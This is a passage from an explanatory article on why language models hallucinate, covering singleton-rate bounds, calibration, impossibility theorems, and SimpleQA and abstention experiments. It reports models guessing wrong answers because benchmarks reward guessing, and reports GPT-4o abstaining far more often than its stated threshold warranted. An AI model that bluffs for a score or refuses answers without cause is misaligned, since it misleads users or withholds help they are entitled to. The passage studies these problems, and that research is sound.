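The bound applies separately to each type of fact, and it may be close to zero for some types that chatbots are known for inventing. The title of a published article usually appears in several places, such as its author's CV and indexes. Few titles are therefore singletons, so calibration does not require a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suspect that invented references have other causes, such as models being too small to store every title. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) draws the general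 lesson that simple counts in the training data can estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate, and that rarely stated facts drive this rate.

The proof's regularity assumption has two parts. After training, all unseen statements must be equally likely to be true, and they must all have the same expected probability of being stated in a document. If only the first part holds, the penalty for the ratio of facts to falsehoods grows in proportion to the number of documents. With a million possible falsehoods per fact, the bound then becomes trivial at about a million documents, which might suggest that enough data could eliminate hallucination.

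Das and Srivastava proved bounds that don't weaken in this way, using only the first part of the assumption. Their bounds depend on the model's innovation rate, the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. They show that calibration and a large enough missing mass together imply innovation, and that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability.

### Why the bound can't be much higher

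Kalai and Vempala also describe a procedure that is nearly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. The procedure memorises every fact in the corpus. If the singleton rate is 20 percent, it outputs a memorised fact chosen uniformly at random 80 percent of the time, and a random unseen statement the other 20 percent. Its miscalibration is at most the error in the estimate of the missing mass, which is less than 0.01 for a million documents.

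This procedure would be a bad language model, but its existence proves that no general lower bound can be much above the singleton rate. Calibration alone forces a model to hallucinate only at about that rate, so if a calibrated model hallucinates more, the excess has another cause.

A low log loss, by contrast, doesn't force a model to hallucinate often. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that writes only the word "yay" 99 percent of the time and otherwise writes what an ordinary language model would. It hallucinates less than 1 percent of the time, and its log loss per document exceeds the ordinary model's by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token, less than 1 percent of the excess loss estimated for the largest Delphi model. The "yay" model is badly miscalibrated, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The link between log loss and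 hallucination therefore depends on training to remove this kind of miscalibration, which happens if the trained model is locally loss-optimal.

### Judging statements and writing them

Kalai and colleagues proved a more general bound in 2025 that covers errors of any kind and allows for prompts and the answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of this work in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

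The lower bound comes from comparing writing statements with judging whether they are valid. To write only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to reject invalid ones. Any language model can therefore be used as a judge of validity, and one that judges badly must also write invalid statements.

Suppose there are V valid statements and E erroneous ones, and the training distribution contains only valid ones. Half of the items on a test are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen at random. The judge accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E. Let m be the share of test items that it misjudges, and let A be the set of statements it accepts. The theorem for a model without prompts is

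error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ, where δ = |q(A) − p(A)|.

Here q(A) is the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements, and p(A) is their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof deals separately with accepted and rejected statements. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E, so accepted errors contribute at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to m.

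Valid statements make up half of the test and are drawn in proportion to their probability in the training distribution, so the rejected ones contribute p(R)/2 to m, or p(R) to 2m, where R is the set of all rejected statements. The model gives R a total probability of at least p(R) − δ. At most V/E of this can be on valid statements, because there are only V of them and the model gives each rejected statement a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, at least p(R) − δ − V/E, must be on errors. Adding the corresponding bound for accepted errors gives the theorem.

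In the birthday example, one date is valid and 364 are wrong, so the judge accepts a date only if its probability is above 1/364. The ideal model gives every date probability 1/365, so the judge rejects them all. The judge's only mistake is rejecting the true date, so m = 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ = 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

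For a model that answers prompts, V becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and E the smallest number of wrong ones. The judge's threshold changes accordingly, and the test draws its prompts from the same distribution as the training data.

### Why training on log loss should make δ small

To see how δ relates to log loss, multiply the probability of every accepted statement by a number s and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The accepted statements had a total probability of q(A), so the new total before rescaling is 1 + (s − 1)q(A). The expected log loss becomes

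L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln [1 + (s − 1)q(A)].

The second term appears because a share p(A) of the training distribution consists of accepted statements, whose probabilities s multiplies. The last term comes from the rescaling, which affects every statement. The slope at s = 1 is

q(A) − p(A),

and its size is δ. Unless δ is zero, some value of s other than 1 lowers the loss.

Suppose the model gives the accepted statements a total probability of 0.6, while their share of the training distribution is 0.5. Then δ = 0.1, and s = 2/3 brings the total down to 0.5. This lowers the loss by 0.020 nats per statement. In general, the best s lowers the loss by at least 2δ², by Pinsker's inequality.

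The same calculation shows why pretraining doesn't produce a model that only repeats its corpus. Suppose the missing mass is 20 percent, and a model gives 99.99 percent of its probability to statements from its training data and spreads the rest evenly over all other statements. If there are more possible errors than training documents, the judge accepts the training statements and rejects the others. The model hardly ever makes an error, but δ is about 0.2. Rescaling would lower its loss by about 1.3 nats per statement and move probability to unseen statements, mostly false ones.

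Kalai and colleagues conclude that δ should be small after pretraining for any family of models powerful enough to approximate this rescaling. This is another form of the assumption of local loss optimality. As with the corrections for semantic calibration, the model has to predict where its own text is heading, in this case whether the statement will be among the accepted ones. That should be easy for a birthday but may be hard for a long text.

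The argument is also weaker when applied to a single type of fact. Pretraining could leave a large δ on birthdays, or miscalibration on any rare topic, because correcting it would barely lower the average loss.

### What δ doesn't test

δ tests calibration only at the threshold 1/E. The smooth calibration error, in contrast, checks for errors across the whole range of forecasts. If a model gives two accepted statements probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 when the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the errors cancel and δ is zero.

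A model that gives every possible statement the same probability also has δ = 0, although almost everything it writes is false. Each statement gets probability 1/(V + E), which is below the threshold, so the judge accepts none of them.

A small δ is therefore weak evidence that a model is calibrated, but because the theorem requires nothing more, its bound also covers many models that are badly calibrated in other ways. If V and E are known well enough to set the threshold, δ is easy to estimate. One can draw samples from the training data and from the model, and compare the share of each to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold.

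### Birthdays with a singleton rate of 20 percent

Kalai and colleagues then apply the theorem to arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a list and independently of the other questions, and "I don't know" is always a valid response. The singleton rate is now the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With at least 99 percent probability, every training method produces a model with

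error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

Suppose 20 percent of the birthday examples are singletons. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so 2/W is 0.0055. With N = 10⁸, the next term is 0.0146, so the error rate is at least about 0.18 − δ. With N = 10⁶, that term rises to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 0.08 − δ. N is the number of birthday examples, not the number of tokens in the corpus.

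The paper also gives a method that produces a calibrated model, with δ = 0, whose error rate is at most

singleton rate × W/(W + 1) + 13/√N,

again with at least 99 percent probability, if W is the same for every question. The table compares the two bounds for birthdays.

| Training examples | Least error rate for any method | Greatest error rate for the calibrated method |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | no bound | 0.33 |
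| 10⁶ | 0.08 − δ | 0.21 |
| 10⁸ | 0.18 − δ | 0.20 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.19 − δ | 0.20 |

For δ = 0, the two bounds are nearly equal when there are many examples. With fewer than about 330,000, the lower bound is negative and implies nothing, because the singleton rate is a less reliable estimate and the proof has to allow for more sampling error. A negative bound doesn't mean that small datasets are safer.

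Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound would be useless here even with unlimited data. Its penalty for the ratio of facts to falsehoods would be at least 300/364, or 0.82, far above the singleton rate. Birthdays also violate its regularity assumption, because knowing Einstein's birthday rules out the other 364 dates for him, while a stranger's birthday could be any date.

The proof of the new bound uses the fact that the training data contain no information about the answers to unseen questions, so we can imagine drawing the right answers only after training has finished. Suppose the judge accepts 30 percent of the dates for an unseen person. The true date is equally likely to be any of them, so the judge wrongly rejects it 70 percent of the time and wrongly accepts a random false date 30 percent of the time. These two error rates add up to 100 percent whatever share the judge accepts. Since true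 and false dates each make up half of the test, the judge gets half of the items about unseen people wrong. Doubling this error gives the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

The calibrated method memorises the answers it has seen. For a question it hasn't seen answered, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the training distribution, and otherwise picks an answer at random. How often it abstains therefore depends on how often writers abstain, not on whether it has learned the answer. People who write about a stranger's birthday usually do so because they know it, so a model calibrated to their text will rarely abstain, even on birthdays it hasn't seen.

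The 20 percent is an average over all birthday questions in the training mix. The calibrated method makes no errors about people whose birthdays it has seen. When it gives a date for anyone else, it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

### Errors on facts that do have a pattern

Some errors come from a model's design rather than from missing information. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the previous two. Kalai and colleagues consider the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". The two words before the pronoun are "out of" in both cases, so the model must give "her" the same probability each time. If that probability is 0.7, the model is wrong 30 percent of the time on the first sentence and at least 70 percent of the time on the second. Its average error rate across the two is at least 50 percent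 whatever the probability, and more training data can't change this.

The main theorem can't detect this error, because with only one wrong answer per question V/E is at least 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for questions with exactly one valid answer. If every question has at least C options, then

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × (lowest possible share of misjudged items),

where the share is the lowest that any model in the family can achieve with any threshold. For the trigram model, C = 2 and the share is 1/2, which gives the 50 percent. This bound has no calibration term, so it applies to miscalibrated models too.

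The main theorem also applies to questions whose answers are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key. If there are many possible messages and the cipher is secure, the theorem implies that a model will give a wrong decryption with probability nearly 1 − δ.

### Assumptions

The theorems assume that the training data contain no errors. Real corpora contain many, and a model calibrated to such a corpus will repeat them. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect real error rates to be higher than their bounds, though they don't prove this.

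The singleton bounds also assume that the facts have no pattern. Some patterns would lower the error rate. A person named Noelle may be more likely to have been born in December, and Kalai and Vempala note that a model may hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day. But weak patterns make little difference, since a model that could narrow every unseen birthday to one month would still be wrong about 29 times out of 30.

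The bound also assumes that users' questions have the same distribution as the questions in the training data. When they don't, errors could be more or less common, though Kalai and colleagues expect them to be more common. If users ask mostly about famous people, the error rate could be far below the singleton rate, and if they ask mostly about people the corpus never mentions, it could be close to 100 percent. When a prompt supplies the facts, the model doesn't need to guess.

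Kalai and Vempala's bound depends on the assumption that each document contains at most one fact. They acknowledge that hallucination might be less likely if documents contained several facts, in which case the bound would no longer apply. Kalai and colleagues' theorem on arbitrary facts assumes that each fact has only one wording, but they say that allowing many should make errors more common.

Finally, the singleton rate estimates the missing mass only if the training documents are independent draws from the distribution. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training. In the extreme case where they kept only one document per fact, every fact would appear exactly once, and the singleton rate would be 100 percent even if the corpus contained every fact that people write about.

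## Whether the bound makes hallucination unavoidable

A calibrated base model invents facts at about the singleton rate, but a model can hallucinate less by giving up some calibration. The bound therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable, though many people have drawn that conclusion from results like this. Kalai and colleagues cite articles in *Nature* and *Scientific American* that make the claim, and they reject it. Kalai and Vempala also warned readers of the original bound against it.

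### Errors that must happen and errors that happen often

In one sense hallucination is trivially inevitable. Kalai and Vempala point out that language models commonly give every possible string some probability, so any such model will eventually state a falsehood. This would be true even of a model that did so once in a billion answers, but users care about the rate.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers a proof that hallucination-free models are mathematically impossible. The proof uses diagonalisation, which means listing all the models in order and constructing, for each one, an input that it answers wrongly. A second theorem shows that every model errs on infinitely many inputs. Using another model to check the answers doesn't help, because the theorem covers the checker too.

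But infinitely many inputs can still be a tiny share of what people ask. The claim that hallucination is inevitable also depends on treating a refusal as a failure. The paper acknowledges that a model can refuse to answer such inputs, but counts this as incompleteness. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response, so the disagreement is partly about whether a model should be expected to answer every question. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* repeated the claim in its title in late 2025. It cites a paper by Suzuki and others whose title calls hallucinations inevitable but adds that they "can be made statistically negligible".

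### Fewer falsehoods at the cost of a worse fit

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds to everything else with "I don't know". If the database is correct, the system makes no errors, but it fits the text distribution very badly because it gives zero probability to nearly everything people write.

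Most models fall between this system and a calibrated one. Suppose 20 percent of birthday questions are about people whose birthdays the model never saw, and it knows the rest. Writers always give a date. For an unseen person, the model abstains with some fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the 365 dates at random. The table shows the share of all questions that get a false answer, the calibration term δ from the bound, and the extra log loss compared with a model that never abstains.

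| Chance of abstaining on an unseen person | False answers | δ | Extra log loss per question, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10.0% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 2.0% | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 | infinite |

In every row, the false answers and δ add up to about 20 percent, as the bound requires. Log loss is lowest in the first row, because the people who wrote the corpus gave dates and the model is trained to predict what they wrote. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus wouldn't solve the problem, since a calibrated model would abstain only as often as writers do.

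### Abstaining without changing the forecasts

A separate rule can decide when to answer without changing the model's probabilities. In the birthday example, the rule could draw two answers to each question from the model that never abstains, and give the user a date only if they match. The answers always match for people whose birthdays the model knows. For everyone else, they match one time in 365. False answers fall from about one question in five to about one in 1,800.

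This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to whatever produces the final text. The model and the rule together form a system with a δ of about 0.2, much like the systems in the bottom rows of the table. But the model's own forecasts remain calibrated, and anyone can still use them to see how uncertain it is.

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues conclude that aligned models shouldn't hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated. That is true of how often the models' output matches what people write, but their confidence in their answers doesn't have to be wrong. Kalai and Vempala present the rise in GPT-4's calibration error after post-training as what their theory suggests, though they note that the measurement used multiple-choice questions, not generated statements. Overconfidence about options A to D does nothing to reduce invented facts. Damani and colleagues'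 models learned to state accurate confidences through reinforcement learning, which shows that accurate confidence can be separated from matching human text.

Abstention doesn't remove every error. A calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 90 percent confident will still get some answers wrong. Raising the threshold reduces errors but leaves more questions unanswered. The threshold also fails where confidence is misleading, for example when a model has learned a popular misconception or when post-training has made it overconfident.

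Calibrated confidence isn't enough without abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so withholding a doubtful answer may be better than labeling it.

For facts that the corpus does contain, Kalai and Vempala mention consulting a database during text generation as another remedy. Even a database built entirely from the training data could help, because a network may fail to store facts it has seen many times. Errors about a document the user supplies are also avoidable in principle, since a checker could compare each statement with the document and discard any that contradict it.

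### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination. *PNAS* published the study in February 2026 and listed its reviewers by initials and institution. These match Kalai and Vempala, whose theory Miao and Kearns were testing.

The researchers began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. To control the singleton rate, they repeated each fact a random number of times, drawn from a distribution that repeats a few facts very often. They trained each model on 10,000 statements and had it generate 10,000 more.

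As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the singleton rate because miscalibration rose too. If the bound applies, a model that hallucinates 50 percent of the time on a corpus made up entirely of singletons must have a miscalibration of at least about 0.5.

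Some of these errors must come from the model's design. A bigram model predicts a film's year from its genre alone, so it can give one drama the year of another even if both appear many times in its training data. A corpus with more singletons probably contains more distinct films to confuse. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the rise came from missing information.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent, and models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned faster.

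They also tried to lower hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating the models. With a singleton rate of 27.65 percent, they trained the smaller T5 model normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5 percent of the biographies ten times each in the final stage. Hallucination in freely written biographies fell by about 40 percent. The model's accuracy on direct questions ended about where it was before the repetition, whereas without repetition it kept improving.

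Arithmetic accounts for much of the fall. Repeating 500 of the 10,000 biographies ten times adds 4,500 copies, which make up 31 percent of the enlarged set. A model that devoted an extra 31 percent of its output to those true biographies, and otherwise wrote as before, would hallucinate 31 percent less. Miao and Kearns give a related explanation, that repetition moves probability towards statements the model is already confident about. They warn that a model might then bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. Repetition also wouldn't help a user who asks for a stranger's birthday.

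Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. For GPT-2, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8 to 10 percent. Repeating examples at both stages gave no improvement in any of the models.

Miao and Kearns write in their introduction that hallucination fell significantly in 6 of 8 configurations, but the significance test they describe in their results is for changes in miscalibration.

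These experiments support the theory's prediction that hallucination rises with the singleton rate, but they can't be used to predict how often a large model will hallucinate. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied so much with the model and the data that they declined to fit a formula. They also controlled which facts were true and how often each appeared, which nobody can do for a corpus of web pages. The result suggests that deduplication may have a drawback. Developers remove repeated documents so that models learn general patterns, but repetition may also be how a model learns which facts it can rely on.

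### Writing only valid text and covering all of it

Another group of impossibility results doesn't involve calibration or probabilities. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a game between an algorithm and an adversary. The adversary secretly picks a language, which here means any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It then reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order. After each one, the algorithm must output a string it hasn't seen. The algorithm wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the secret language. It can check whether a string belongs to any particular candidate, but *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that it can't ask whether a string belongs to the secret language.

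Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm wins this game for every such list. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying the adversary's language is often impossible. An algorithm can therefore learn to write only valid new strings without knowing the full set of valid strings.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the algorithm keeps a chain of candidate languages, each containing everything revealed so far and lying inside the one before, and draws its output from the smallest one it has considered. Eventually the secret language is in the chain, and every later candidate is a subset of it, so from then on the output is valid. But the output may leave out much of the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas give the example of a language that contains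 all strings. An algorithm that outputs only strings of even length wins the game but misses infinitely many valid strings.

According to Kalai and colleagues, these works show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. To see why, suppose the candidate languages are the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each number n, the set of all of them except n. Suppose also that an algorithm always settles on exactly the right set.

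The adversary reveals numbers but holds back 7 until the algorithm guesses "everything except 7", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The adversary then reveals 7, holds back a larger number it hasn't shown yet, and repeats this forever. Every number eventually appears, so the secret language is the set of all numbers. But the algorithm keeps guessing sets that leave one out, so it never settles on the right answer.

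An algorithm that didn't need exact coverage could always avoid the smallest number it hadn't seen. It would eventually stop making errors, and it would never leave out more than one number. An algorithm that had to cover every number that might be valid would keep producing 7 even when 7 was invalid.

These results resemble the calibration bound in that a model meant to cover everything people write must risk being wrong on statements it can't verify. But their assumptions differ greatly. In the game, the adversary can choose the most misleading order of examples, the algorithm has unlimited time, and the theorems concern what eventually happens. The calibration bound assumes random draws from a fixed distribution and gives an error rate for a finite corpus. Neither implies the other, and neither rules out an assistant that avoids hallucination by leaving many true things unsaid.

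*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes the game by allowing errors to continue forever at a limited rate. It proves that, for some collections of languages, even a rate just below 100 percent isn't achievable. By Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, any such collection must be too large to put on a numbered list. All the languages that computer programs can recognise fit on such a list, so this result has little bearing on real software.

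### Tests that reward guessing

Abstaining could help models avoid many false statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with even a 1 percent chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give "I don't know" some credit, but possibly less than it gives an answer containing factual errors. Searching the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still raises its expected score by guessing when the search fails.

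Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, illustrate this. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and didn't answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini moved slightly ahead, with 21.8 percent right compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini.

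Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. The instructions give a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model that is 90 percent sure expects to gain 0.6 by answering, and one that is 60 percent sure expects to lose 0.6. Stating the threshold matters because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one might each be best under some unstated penalty. With the threshold in the question, one model can do well at every setting. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such rules to the established benchmarks, since a few separate hallucination tests would carry little weight against them.

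In February 2026 they tried this on four commercial models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a way to reduce hallucination that is much like the matching rule in the birthday example. The model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the results without a stated scoring rule, in percent. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by about a percentage point.

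| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check cut the number of wrong answers for every model, by about a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and about two-thirds for the others. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about an accuracy ranking would leave it out. The check worked less well than in the birthday example because real models often give the same wrong answer twice. Claude Opus 4.5 was still wrong on 37 percent of the questions it answered after the check. The questions were unusually hard, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models make things up in everyday use.

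With a stated penalty of 1 point for errors, the check improved every model's score. It also improved scores with no penalty, but under a different procedure in which the model had to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. Their experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise one method of reducing guessing, but it doesn't show that benchmarks caused the guessing.

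### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model that abstains more under the new instructions may not be weighing its confidence against the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four openly released models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91 percent.

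But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one point. Without the line, a higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less often. For one version, the model treated up to 40 percent of the questions inconsistently, declining to answer at one threshold and answering at a higher one. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was right, the threshold barely affected their decisions.

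The four commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, so larger models may follow the rule better. But Moon cites a study by Kumaran and others in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions at a threshold of only 10 percent. Unless nearly half of its best guesses had less than a 10 percent chance of being right, it was abstaining too often.

Moon then moved the decision outside the model, as in the birthday example. A program estimated the chance that each answer was right and withheld the answer if the estimate was below the threshold, so raising the threshold could never lead to more answers. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5 when Moon fitted the estimates on the test questions themselves. But the method did worse than the instruction at 0.75 when Moon fitted the estimates on one set of trivia questions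 and applied them to another. Abstention can reduce hallucination without changing a model's forecasts, but the rule for abstaining needs confidence estimates calibrated for the questions people actually ask.
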